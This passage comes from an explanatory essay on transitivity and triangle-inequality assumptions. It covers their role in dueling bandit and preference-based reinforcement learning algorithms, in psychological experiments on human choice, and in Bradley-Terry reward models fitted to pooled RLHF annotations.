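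The same argument works for any increasing curve that is concave above zero. Yue and colleagues give a model with normally distributed noise as another example. The argument also covers the partial return and regret models, which both use the logistic function. A clear violation by one person would therefore count against both models, but a lack of violations would not help to choose between them.

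### Differences too small to notice

The argument fails if people cannot notice small differences. Suppose someone prefers sweeter coffee but can hardly taste a one-gram difference in sugar. Cup A has one gram more than cup B, which has one gram more than cup C. The person picks A over B 51% of the time and B over C 51% of the time, but picks A over C 90% of the time because a two-gram difference is easy to taste.

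These choices satisfy strong transitivity but break the triangle inequality, because 0.4 is more than 0.01 + 0.01. The curve linking the difference in sweetness to choice is almost flat near zero and becomes steep once the difference is noticeable, so it is not concave. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the neighbouring cups would predict that A beats C only 52% of the time.

The numbers are the same as in the duels between B and C above. If the cups were versions of a product, the algorithm could use thousands of duels to compare B and C, although most customers would prefer A to C. The same problem could arise when a person compares robot motions that differ by a few millimetres.

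Yue and colleagues note that their analysis still works if the triangle inequality holds after its right-hand side is multiplied by a constant. For the coffee drinker, this constant would have to be at least 20, which would raise the bound on the regret of each duel from 0.03 to 0.41. No constant covers every possible pair of neighbours, because their gaps can be arbitrarily close to zero.

### From options to policies

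In reinforcement learning, the options are policies, but a person usually compares trajectories. If outcomes are random, one policy can produce many trajectories, and *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that even a perfect judge's choices can then be misleading about which policy is better. Suppose one policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 0.01. The first policy's average return is 0.1, ten times the second's, but a judge who always picks the trajectory with the higher return picks the second policy's trajectory in 90% of comparisons.

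Xu and colleagues' Proposition 1 says that such a judge can also produce a cycle. Their proof uses three policies:

| Policy | Return | Average return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 | Beats R 52% of the time |
| Q | Always 0.02 | 0.020 | Beats P 80% of the time |
| R | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.300 | Beats Q 60% of the time |

None of the three policies beats both of the others, even though the judge never makes a mistake and ranks trajectories in a consistent order. A cycle between policies is therefore not evidence that a person's preferences are inconsistent.

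Xu and colleagues respond by making an assumption about policies. Let $\phi_s(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be the preference gap between trajectories that two policies produce from state *s*. Assumption 1 says that for some constant $C_0 > 0$, whenever $\pi_1$ has the higher value,

$$\phi_s(\pi_1,\pi_2) \ge C_0\,\big[V^{\pi_1}(s) - V^{\pi_2}(s)\big]$$

A policy with a higher average return must therefore win more than half the time, and the excess over one half must be at least proportional to its advantage in average return. The policy with the highest average return then beats every other. The policy that earns 1 with probability 0.1 violates the assumption because its average return is 0.09 higher but its preference gap is −0.4.

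Proposition 2 gives two cases where Assumption 1, strong transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality all hold for policies. In the first, the preference gap between two trajectories is proportional to the difference in their returns. Averaging preserves this proportionality, so the gap between two policies is proportional to the difference in their values, and the triangle inequality becomes an equality. In the second, actions have deterministic outcomes and the better trajectory is preferred with the same probability in every comparison. Each policy then produces a single trajectory, and the three gaps between three policies are equal, which satisfies both strong transitivity and the triangle inequality.

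Applying the Bradley-Terry model to trajectories is not enough when outcomes are random. With β = 1, the policy that earns 1 with probability 0.1 wins about 52% of comparisons against the steady one. At this level of noise, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the range of returns, so the result is close to the proportional case. With β = 50, the same policy wins only about 44%, even though it is the better one. A more reliable judge can thus lead the learner to the wrong policy. Collecting more comparisons would not correct this, because the probabilities favour the wrong policy.

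A judge who follows the regret model from the previous section would not have this problem. In that model, a risky action with good odds has no regret even when it fails. But the judge has to know the odds, which a single trajectory does not reveal.

### Backward induction with duels

Under Assumption 1, Xu and colleagues can find a nearly optimal policy without estimating any rewards or values. Their algorithm, Preference-based Policy Search, works backwards from the last step of the task:

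1. In each state at the last step, a dueling bandit algorithm treats the available actions as its options and finds the best one from a person's comparisons.
2. In each state one step earlier, the learner tries an action in a simulator and then follows the actions it has already chosen until the task ends. It does the same with a second action.
3. The person compares the two resulting trajectories, and the dueling bandit algorithm uses the answer to decide which actions to compare next.
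4. When it has found the best action in every state at this step, the learner moves back another step.

This is the same backward calculation that solves the Bellman optimality equation, except that duels replace the maximum over actions. The learner never computes the values, because comparisons of segments of equal length do not determine them.

If the task has *H* steps, the algorithm allows a loss of at most ε/*H* at each step, so the whole policy loses at most ε. (In this part, ε is the allowed loss, not a preference gap.) With *S* states and *A* actions, and a dueling bandit algorithm that requires strong transitivity, the number of comparisons is at most proportional to

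$$\frac{H^2 S A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. For a task with 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and an allowed loss of 0.1, this expression is 4 million. No one could collect that many answers for such a small task, so the bound is mainly useful for showing how the difficulty grows. Xu and colleagues' lower bound is smaller by a factor of about *H*², which leaves room for improvement.

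Without a simulator, the learner can't choose which state to start from. So a second algorithm, Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS), gives itself an artificial reward of 1 for reaching a chosen state. Once it has learned to get there, it compares actions as before. The table shows the main terms from the analysis of several versions, for small ε and without logarithmic factors.

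| Version | Conditions besides Assumption 1 | Steps in the environment | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy fixed in advance | Strong transitivity | *H*³*S*²*A*/ε³ | *H*²*SA*/ε² |
| Accuracy not fixed, using Beat the Mean | Strong transitivity and triangle inequality | *H*²*S*²*A*/ε² | *HS*²*A*/ε² |
| Two phases | Strong transitivity | *H*²*S*²*A*/ε² | *HS*²*A*/ε² |

The middle version takes fewer steps than the one above it but needs more comparisons. It requires the triangle inequality only because it uses Beat the Mean, a dueling bandit algorithm that can run without a target accuracy. The two-phase version first estimates how often the learner can reach each state, then sets a suitable target accuracy for each. It achieves the same rates without the triangle inequality, so the assumption is convenient for this task but not necessary.

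Xu and colleagues tested PEPS on a 4-by-4 grid and on random environments with 20 states, repeating each experiment 32 times. When a Bradley-Terry model generated the answers, PEPS did better than two earlier methods in both settings. It also did better with a judge who never erred, even in the random environments, where a perfect judge can in principle mislead it. With very noisy answers on the grid, it did about as well as the others. The learner had only two to eight episodes per state, far fewer than the bounds require. Programs gave all the answers, so the experiments did not test whether people satisfy Assumption 1.

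### Search-engine data that break the conditions

*Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) gives evidence from real users of arXiv's full-text search engine. The study compared six ranking methods by mixing their results and counting clicks. The table shows the preference gap of each row's method over each column's.

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
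| B | | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| C | | | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| D | | | | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| E | | | | | 0.01 |

The methods have a consistent order from A to F, apart from a tie between D and F. But strong transitivity fails. A beats B by 0.05 and B beats D by 0.06, so A should beat D by at least 0.06, and the actual gap is 0.04. Yue and Joachims therefore relax the condition by a factor γ of at least 1. If A is the best option, and B is better than C, they require

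$$\gamma\,\varepsilon(A,C) \ge \max\big[\varepsilon(A,B),\ \varepsilon(B,C)\big]$$

With γ = 1 this is strong transitivity. The search data require γ = 1.5, because 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.06.

Yue and Joachims also say that these data satisfy the stochastic triangle inequality and that transitivity is much easier to violate in practice. But the inequality fails in their own figures. A beats C by 0.05 and C beats E by 0.01, so A should beat E by at most 0.06, but the gap is 0.11. The inequality also fails for A, D and E and for A, D and F. Rounding cannot explain these three violations. The right-hand side of the inequality would have to be multiplied by 2.75 to cover them all.

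Of the 20 possible sets of three methods, the gaps printed in the table violate the triangle inequality in eight and strong transitivity in four. The pattern resembles the coffee example, since A has a large advantage over E although the intermediate steps are small. But the gaps are estimates, and the table gives no margins of error, so some violations could be due to chance when the gaps are only a few percentage points. The clicks also come from many users, so they can't show whether any individual's choices obey the conditions. Laboratory tests address that question more directly.

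### How Beat the Mean uses the relaxed condition

Interleaved Filter depends heavily on strong transitivity. Yue and Joachims simulated options where each one is especially likely to lose to the option ranked just above it. The algorithm's candidate then tends to move up one place at a time, as in the 999-step example. With 500 options, regret began to grow much faster than the number of options when γ reached around 1.3, a value lower than the search data require.

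Beat the Mean compares each remaining option with randomly chosen opponents instead of with a candidate, and records how often the option wins. The algorithm removes the option with the lowest win rate, along with all of its comparisons, once it falls far enough behind the option with the highest.

The triangle inequality guarantees that the best option's average exceeds the worst option's by at least the pairwise gap between them. For every other option *j*, the best option's gap over *j* plus *j*'s gap over the worst is at least the gap between best and worst, and averaging over the opponents preserves this bound. The relaxed transitivity condition limits how far any other option can be ahead of the worst, which determines how large a difference the algorithm needs before removing an option.

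The bound on regret is proportional to

$$\frac{\gamma^7 K \log T}{\varepsilon_{\min}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the best option's smallest gap over any other. With γ = 1.5 the factor γ⁷ is about 17. The algorithm also has to know a suitable γ in advance, although estimating it requires the choice probabilities that the algorithm is trying to learn. In simulations, its regret grew roughly in proportion to the number of options even when strong transitivity failed, and it varied much less between runs than that of Interleaved Filter.

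### Algorithms that need only a winner

Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015) note that both early algorithms require a complete order of the options. This requirement rules out a cycle among three poor options, even if one good option beats all of them. A weaker requirement is that a Condorcet winner exists, which is an option that beats every other option more than half the time.

*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) uses this requirement for preferences that change over time, such as people's taste in films at different times of year. In one of its examples, option 1 beats options 2 and 3 55% of the time each, while option 2 always beats option 3. Option 1 is the Condorcet winner, but strong transitivity fails badly and the relaxed condition needs γ = 10, which would make the factor γ⁷ in the bound for Beat the Mean 10 million. If we count a duel of an option with itself as half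 a win, option 2 has an average win rate of 65% and option 1 only 53%, so an algorithm that keeps the option with the highest average would wrongly choose option 2.

ANACONDA instead estimates the gap between each pair separately and removes an option when another has clearly beaten it over a stretch of time. This makes learning about each pair slower. Beat the Mean can use every comparison it records for an option to estimate that option's average. ANACONDA selects both options at random, so with 100 options, a given ordered pair comes up on average only once in 10,000 duels until the algorithm has removed some options.

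Its regret grows in proportion to the square root of *ST*, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of options, where *S* is now the number of times the winner changes. With nine changes in a million duels, the square root of *ST* is 3,000. The square root replaces the logarithm in the earlier bounds because the preferences change, not because transitivity is dropped. Kleine Buening and Saha do need a kind of transitivity for their stronger results, in which small or brief changes of winner add little to the regret.

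Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner, as with policies P, Q and R. One alternative is the von Neumann winner, a random mixture of options that no single option beats more than half the time. For these three policies, the mixture uses P 24% of the time, Q 5% and R 71%. Its average return is about 0.26, compared with 0.30 for always using R. The mixture is a reasonable choice for winning comparisons, but it does not maximise reward. Xu and colleagues also point out that finding it usually involves an exponential number of policies. With 4 actions in each of 100 states, there are 4¹⁰⁰ policies.

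### Where the assumptions remain in 2026

Recent work that builds on Beat the Mean still uses both conditions. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) aims to make two runs of an algorithm request the same comparisons in the same order, even though the answers contain different random errors, which would let other researchers reproduce or audit a data collection. The two runs share the algorithm's internal random numbers, and the probability that they differ at any point must be at most ρ.

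Their algorithms round the estimated averages to a shared random grid, so that small differences in the answers rarely change which option the algorithm removes. Both finite-option algorithms assume the stochastic triangle inequality. Let *H* now be the sum of 1/ε over the best option's gaps. The bounds on regret, without logarithmic factors, are proportional to

$$\frac{\gamma^8 K^4 H}{\rho^2} \quad\text{(relaxed transitivity)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{K^2 H}{\rho^2} \quad\text{(strong transitivity)}$$

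The difference arises because the best option may not have the highest average under relaxed transitivity. Deb and colleagues give an example with choice probabilities of 0.55 for A over B, 0.80 for A over C and 0.95 for B over C. These satisfy the relaxed condition with γ = 1.5, but B has a slightly higher average than A. The algorithm therefore has to remove one option at a time and recalculate the averages each time. With strong transitivity, the best option always has the highest average, so the algorithm can remove several others at once. For ten options, the bound is lower by a factor of 100 even before counting γ. Whether a better algorithm could close this gap is an open question.

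The relaxed version assumes the transitivity condition for every set of three options, including those without the best one. This is a much stronger assumption in the search-engine data. C beats D by 0.04 and D beats E by 0.04, but C beats E by only 0.01, so γ has to be at least 4. That raises γ⁸ from about 26 to more than 65,000. No finite γ works for D, E and F, because the printed gap between D and F is zero. The strong version applies its conditions only to sets that include the best option, but A, B and D violate them.

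Deb and colleagues tested the strong version with a language model judging six summary styles. They required identical questions in at least 75% of paired runs and achieved 79.5%, whereas no two runs of Beat the Mean had identical questions. The test measured agreement and regret but did not check whether the judge's choices obeyed the triangle inequality.

The third algorithm doesn't require the inequality, but it assumes more about how choices are made. Each option has known features, its score is a weighted sum of them, and a known increasing curve turns score differences into choice probabilities. The curve doesn't have to be concave, so the algorithm can represent choices that break the triangle inequality, such as the coffee drinker's. But the bound on regret is inversely proportional to a lower limit on the curve's slope. If people hardly notice small differences, the slope near zero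 is tiny, the bound becomes very large, and the algorithm needs many comparisons to learn from those differences.

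## Tests of transitivity and of the random-ranking inequality in people

Psychologists test whether one person's choices obey conditions like those in the previous section by asking that person the same question many times, with other questions in between so that the person doesn't repeat a remembered answer. They have mostly tested two other conditions, weak stochastic transitivity and the random-ranking triangle inequality.

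### Preferences that change between choices

The random-ranking inequality allows a person's preferences to change, as long as each choice follows a consistent ranking. Suppose that a person draws a ranking of A, B and C at random before every choice. Consider three statements about the ranking: A is above B, B is above C, and C is above A. They cannot all be true, because that would be a cycle, and they cannot all be false, because that would be the reverse cycle. Every ranking therefore makes one or two of them true, and averaging over rankings gives

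$$1 \;\le\; P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \;\le\; 2$$

If the person must pick one option from each pair, P(C over A) is 1 − P(A over C), and the upper limit becomes

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \;\le\; 1$$

The lower limit is the same inequality with A and C swapped.

If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the random-ranking inequality requires A to beat C at least 40% of the time. A person reaches this minimum by using the ranking ABC 40% of the time, BCA 30% and CAB 30%. These choices break weak transitivity, because C beats A 60% of the time. Another person might use ABC 45% of the time, ACB 25%, BAC 25% and CBA 5%. A then beats C 95% of the time, which breaks the stochastic triangle inequality. The table shows how often A may beat C under each condition.

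| Condition | A over B and B over C both 70% | Both 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | At least 50% | At least 50% |
| Strong transitivity | At least 70% | At least 90% |
| Stochastic triangle inequality | At most 90% | No limit |
| Random-ranking inequality | At least 40% | At least 80% |

The random-ranking inequality is thus looser than weak transitivity when preferences are moderate and stricter when they are strong.

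*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student who regularly offers his adviser a choice between two meeting places. She always picks the one closer to her classroom, but she teaches in a different building on each of three days. She picks the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle even though she always follows the same sensible rule. Another student's adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His choices satisfy weak transitivity, but no mixture of rankings can produce them.

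With up to five options, the inequalities are also sufficient, so if every set of three options satisfies them, some mixture of rankings reproduces all the choice probabilities. With six or more options, this is not guaranteed. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (Yu, Dana and Kable, 2022) reports that only 5% of all possible combinations of probabilities for five options satisfy the inequalities. Weak transitivity allows about 12%, because 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns of majority choices are transitive.

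### Tversky's gambles

In 1969, Tversky designed an experiment to produce cycles. Sleboda and Sokolowska (2017), in *Measurements of Rationality*, explain his reasoning with his example of three job candidates, X, Y and Z. An employer cares most about intelligence but ignores small differences in it. X is slightly less intelligent than Y, who is slightly less intelligent than Z, so the employer compares each pair on experience and prefers X to Y and Y to Z. The difference in intelligence between X and Z is large enough to notice, so the employer prefers Z to X.

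Tversky's five gambles followed the same plan. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24, while the prize fell from $28.00 to $22.40 in 2007 dollars. Neighbouring gambles differ by about 4 percentage points in the chance of winning, so a person who ignores this difference picks the larger prize. The two extreme gambles differ by about 17 points, and the same person may then pick the better chance.

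Eighteen people volunteered, and Tversky kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles in a screening test. Each person chose between the two gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if a person picked it over the other more than half the time, and concluded from the resulting cycles that people could be intransitive.

Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed these data with the random-ranking inequality. Two of the eight people satisfied it for every set of three gambles. The other six violated it at least once, but only one did so significantly (*p* = 0.01), and another was borderline (*p* = 0.05). They cite a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne that also found only one significant violation of weak transitivity. They counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the 1985 reanalysis.

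### How chance produces cycles

Suppose a person has no preferences and answers every question by tossing a coin. All the choice probabilities are 0.5, which satisfies every condition in the table. But the observed majority for each pair is random. If each pair gets an odd number of answers, so that there are no ties, three options have eight possible patterns of majorities. Two of these are cycles, so the person appears to break weak transitivity 25% of the time. With five options, this rises to 88%. Asking more questions about each pair does not lower these rates, because the majorities remain random.

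A proper test therefore has to compare the data with the best explanation that satisfies the inequalities. Regenwetter and colleagues find the probabilities that make the observed choices most likely while satisfying all the inequalities at once. They then find the most likely probabilities without any constraint, and calculate

$$G^2 = 2 \log \frac{\text{highest likelihood without constraints}}{\text{highest likelihood with the inequalities}}$$

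$G^2$ is zero if the observed shares satisfy the inequalities and grows as they move further away. A standard chi-square test would give the wrong *p*-value, since the data can also fall on the permitted side of a boundary by chance. One of Tversky's participants violated a single inequality, with $G^2$ = 0.71. If this person's true probabilities were exactly on the boundary, half of all samples would satisfy the inequality and give a value of zero. The *p*-value is therefore half the usual one, 0.20 instead of 0.40. When several inequalities meet near the data, the test uses a weighted mixture of chi-square distributions (a chi-bar-square distribution).

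Counting violations can be misleading. Another of Tversky's participants violated six inequalities, but all by small amounts (*p* = 0.34), so the evidence against the inequalities was weaker than for the participant who violated only one.

### The experiment without screening

Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 18 students, whom they did not screen. The three sets of gambles were an updated version of Tversky's, a set of cash gambles with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and coffees. Each student answered every question 20 times. At the end, the computer picked one of the student's choices at random, and the student played that gamble for real.

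| Gambles | Satisfied the random-ranking inequality | Broke it, but not significantly | Broke it significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky's, in 2007 dollars | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Cash, equal expected values | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Prizes other than cash | 12 | 6 | 0 |

In the paper's table, 36 of the 54 sets of choices satisfied the inequality exactly, although the text gives 23. Only two violated it significantly at the 5% level, and chance could produce 2.7 such violations on average. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences.

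This is convincing for most of the students, but both significant violations came from the same person, and each had a *p*-value below 0.01. If the three sets of gambles were independent and everyone followed the random-ranking model, the chance that at least one of 18 people would produce two such results would be about half a percent. At least this student probably did not follow the model.

The researchers also reanalysed 107 earlier data sets that combined answers from many people. Twelve broke the inequality, four of them significantly, which again is no more than expected by chance. But we can learn little about individuals from combined answers. Two earlier studies had many answers from each individual and no screening. One found no significant violations among five people, and the other found four among 12 gray jays.

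### Cycles that the test can miss

Passing the test does not prove that a person's preferences are transitive. Suppose someone always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but gives the wrong answer a third of the time. The three choice probabilities are each two thirds, as for the adviser with three classrooms, so they add up to 2 and satisfy the inequality. A person with a cyclical preference violates the inequality only if their answers follow the cycle more than two thirds of the time on average.

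Regenwetter and colleagues estimated how often their test detects violations by simulating choices from 1,000 randomly selected combinations of probabilities that break the inequality. The test rejected 76.6% of them. This figure does not cover people with cyclic preferences whose errors make their choice probabilities satisfy the inequality.

Changes in preference can also hide cycles. If a person follows the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A in half the sessions and the reverse cycle in the other half, every choice probability is 50%. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might explain their data too, but they prefer the simpler model.

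*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011), a published comment, contrasts the random-ranking test with an alternative. The random-ranking test assumes that people draw a new preference for every choice. Other researchers assume that preferences stay the same for a while and that people make errors, and they estimate the error rate by repeating questions. They can then look at complete patterns of answers. The person who alternates between two cycles would give a cyclical pattern in every session, whereas independent answers with the same choice probabilities would form one only a quarter of the time.

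Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, give more direct evidence for cycles. They review six replications of Tversky's experiment and fit a model in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time. The model fits most individuals very well, and many of them break weak transitivity in the way it predicts. This does not directly contradict the results of Regenwetter and colleagues, since choices can break weak transitivity and still satisfy the random-ranking inequality. But a mixture of rankings does not explain why the cycles go in the direction Tversky's theory predicts.

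### People with frontal brain damage

Earlier studies had found that people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, made more cyclical choices than others. Yu and colleagues studied whether these people had intransitive preferences or merely unstable ones. They tested 13 people with such damage, ten with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people. Participants chose between artworks, brands of chocolate bar and gambles. Each category had five options, and participants chose between each of the ten possible pairs 15 times.

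| Group | Significant violations of the random-ranking inequality |
|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | 0 of 39 tests |
| Other frontal damage | 1 of 30 |
| Healthy | 5 of 60 |

Yu and colleagues also fitted a model of choices and response times in which evidence for one option builds up with random fluctuations. The fluctuations were larger in the people with ventromedial damage than in either of the other groups. On separate questions that participants answered only once, the people with ventromedial damage contradicted their own overall ranking 9.9% of the time, and healthy people 5.7%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the damage makes preferences unstable but leaves them transitive.

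The evidence for instability is stronger than the evidence for transitivity. The three probabilities around a cycle can add up to more than the limit of 2 only if they average more than two thirds. The more a person's answers vary, the closer the probabilities are to one half and the harder it is to break the inequality. This may explain why the healthy participants had more violations than the patients. The healthy participants' results also fit the inequality less well for gambles than for other options. Four of the 20 broke it significantly when choosing between gambles, while chance would produce about one.

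### Similar options and strong transitivity

Strong transitivity is much more demanding, and people may violate it partly because similar options are easier to compare. Suppose someone likes Indian and Thai food equally and picks each half the time. If two Indian restaurants serve the same meal but one charges £1 less, the person always picks the cheaper one. A pound has little effect on the choice between Indian and Thai food, so they might choose the cheaper Indian meal over the Thai meal only 52% of the time, whereas strong transitivity would require 100%.

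These choices satisfy weak transitivity, the random-ranking inequality and the stochastic triangle inequality. The person's appetite changes from day to day, but the two Indian meals rise and fall in the ranking together, with the cheaper one always just ahead. A Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this, because it uses one score difference to represent both how much better an option is and how reliably a person chooses it. The coffee drinker in the previous section showed the opposite pattern, in which differences between neighbouring options were too small to notice.

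In Yu and colleagues' data, one patient chose chocolate bar A over D every time and D over C 60% of the time, but chose A over C only 67% of the time. Two rankings are enough to explain these choices. If the patient used ABDCE 60% of the time and CABED 40%, all ten predicted pairwise percentages would be within 7 points of the observed ones. On this reading, the patient sometimes wanted C most and at other times ranked it near the bottom.

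### A check of all four conditions

The experiments by Regenwetter and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues did not test the stochastic triangle inequality. However, Yu and colleagues' paper gives the full choice percentages for four patients. The data cover three categories per patient and ten sets of three options per category, so violations of each condition can be counted across 120 sets.

| Condition | Sets of three that break it |
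|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | 4 of 120 |
| Strong transitivity | 50 of the 116 without a cycle |
| Stochastic triangle inequality | 11 of the 116 without a cycle |
| Random-ranking inequality | 2 of 120 |

These counts include violations due to chance. Seven of the 11 violations of the stochastic triangle inequality would have disappeared if one of the 45 answers had been different. In the largest violation, a patient chose gamble C over B 53% of the time, B over E 53% and C over E 80%. The preference gap between C and E is 0.30, while the other two gaps add up to 0.07. But the difference between 0.30 and 0.07 has a standard error of about 0.21, so even this violation could easily be due to chance.

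Chance affects strong transitivity more. If two options are equally good, the one that narrowly wins their direct comparison will often do slightly worse against a third option, which counts as a violation. The four patients were also the ones who made significantly more cyclical choices than healthy people in the separate set of questions, so the counts are not estimates of how often people in general break each condition. The counts give no clear evidence against the stochastic triangle inequality, but 15 answers per question are too few to show that it holds.

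### Testing whether transitivity holds

The tests above assume that a condition holds and reject it if the data fit badly. With few answers, they may fail to reject a false condition. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) instead assumes that weak transitivity fails, so rejecting that assumption is evidence that weak transitivity holds.

The calculation begins by measuring how far each observed share *x* is from one half, given *n* answers:

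$$D(x) = 2n\,\big[x \log(2x) + (1-x)\log(2-2x)\big]$$

Suppose a person answers each question 100 times and chooses A over B 60 times, B over C 60 times and A over C 80 times. Weak transitivity could still fail in two ways. A might really beat C no more than half the time, in which case the observed 80% has a distance of 38.5. Or A might really beat B, and B beat C, no more than half the time, in which case the two distances add up to 8.1. The test uses the smaller number, 8.1. Since this is above the 5% cutoff of 4.23, we can conclude that weak transitivity holds for these three options. With 20 answers per question, the same percentages would give only 1.6, which is too small to support a conclusion.

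With more than three options, the test repeats this calculation for every set of three and keeps the smallest result, so a single close set can prevent a conclusion about all of them. Toyoda proves that the same cutoff works for any number of options once there are enough answers per question.

The paper tests the method only in simulations, with 100 to 900 answers per question. The rate of false conclusions stayed close to 5% in the most difficult case. The new test was generally less likely than an earlier method to confirm weak transitivity when every preference gap was 0.05, but it needed fewer answers to do so when the gaps were 0.15. Toyoda suggests using the test to check whether data suit ranking algorithms that need only weak transitivity, and leaves a similar test for strong transitivity to future work.

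The number of answers needed is a serious obstacle with human participants, since 100 answers per question with five options would mean 1,000 choices. When the formula is applied to the 12 sets of percentages from Yu and colleagues' four patients, with 15 answers per question, only one result is above the cutoff, which is only approximate for so few answers. In that set of gambles, a patient chose A over B every time, B over C 93% of the time and A over C 87% of the time, and the smallest distance is 9.0. The random-ranking inequality requires A to beat C at least 93% of the time, so these choices violate it, and the violation is nearly significant (*p* = 0.05). The choices are therefore fairly good evidence for a stable order and weak evidence against a mixture of rankings.

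### When people answer each question once

Many surveys ask each question only once, which makes cycles harder to interpret. Besides truly intransitive behaviour, *Testing Transitivity* lists random error, changing preferences and individual differences as possible explanations of a violation. A single set of answers from one person is not enough to distinguish intransitivity from error or a change of mind.

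In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, Tyumeneva and Vergeles (2021) showed 250 students pairs of reasons for studying and asked which reason in each pair was more important to them. The reasons concerned interest in the subject, practical benefits such as a diploma, and social life. Each student's answers contained 27 sets of three comparisons. On average, 5% of these sets were cycles, in which a student ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of sets. No cycles appeared in the answers of 152 students, but one student had cycles in 44% of the sets.

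An earlier study, cited for comparison, found that about 4% of people's judgements were intransitive even for height and weight. People's heights have a true order, so cycles at this rate can come from errors alone. But students varied widely around the average, and some had far more cycles than this kind of error would explain.

In a second study, 94 other students could also answer that two reasons were equally important. The average violation rate was 4%, almost the same as before. Tyumeneva and Vergeles take this as a sign that the extra option does not solve the problem. However, the two rates are not directly comparable, because 14 of the 27 possible patterns of three answers are intransitive with the extra option, compared with two of eight without it. Students who often answered "equally important" also tended to have more violations, which suggests that many inconsistencies involved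 reasons that mattered to them about equally.

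## Preference data for language models: annotator cycles and AI judges

The experiments in the previous section asked one person the same questions many times, whereas developers of language models collect a few answers from each of many annotators, who read two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to the pooled answers and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. A reward model gives each response a single score, so the preferences it predicts are always transitive. Fitting one to pooled answers therefore assumes that the group's preferences are transitive, but they can be intransitive even if every annotator's own preferences are transitive.

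### Three consistent annotators

Suppose three annotators rank three responses as ABC, BCA and CAB. The first and third prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

The choice probabilities are the same as for the adviser with three classrooms in the previous section. The pooled data therefore satisfy the random-ranking inequality with equality but violate weak transitivity.

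If the data contain each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. It would make the same predictions if the annotators had chosen at random. More answers from the same three annotators would not change these predictions.

A missing pair causes a larger error. If nobody compares C with A, the model can fit the other two pairs perfectly, with odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C. Multiplying the odds gives 4 to 1, so the model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time. The true figure is 33%, but nobody could detect the error from the data on the other two pairs.

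Fitting a separate reward function to each annotator would solve the problem, since each person's answers follow a simple order. But this requires a record of who gave each answer, and enough answers from each person.

### When no single score fits a group

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) study when a group's preferences rule out a reward model. They require only that the model give a higher score to whichever response the majority prefers, and they assume no particular formula for choice probabilities. They prove that, if there are no ties, such a model exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

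Looking for cycles of three is enough. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

To estimate how common cycles might be, Liu and colleagues simulated different ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6% of these divisions produced a cycle. Three annotators who each draw a ranking uniformly at random form a cycle at a similar rate, one time in 18.

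With more responses, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain. For *n* responses and at least three annotators with random rankings, Liu and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. This is less damaging to reward models than it sounds. A hundred responses contain 161,700 sets of three, so a panel of three would produce about 9,000 cycles on average, but the other 94% of sets would have none. The theorem shows that a reward model cannot be right about every pair, and leaves open how many pairs it gets wrong.

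Completely random rankings are unrealistic, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which some responses tend to rank higher than others. Each response has a weight, and a person fills in a ranking from the top, choosing each next response with a probability proportional to its weight. For responses with weights $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$, the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers the first is

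$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so a single score represents the whole population perfectly, and cycles arise only because the panel is a small sample. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a panel of three forms a cycle one time in 30, and the rate approaches zero as the panel grows. The Luce version of the theorem is therefore a warning about small panels and is no evidence that the population itself has cyclic preferences.

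### Evidence from human comparisons

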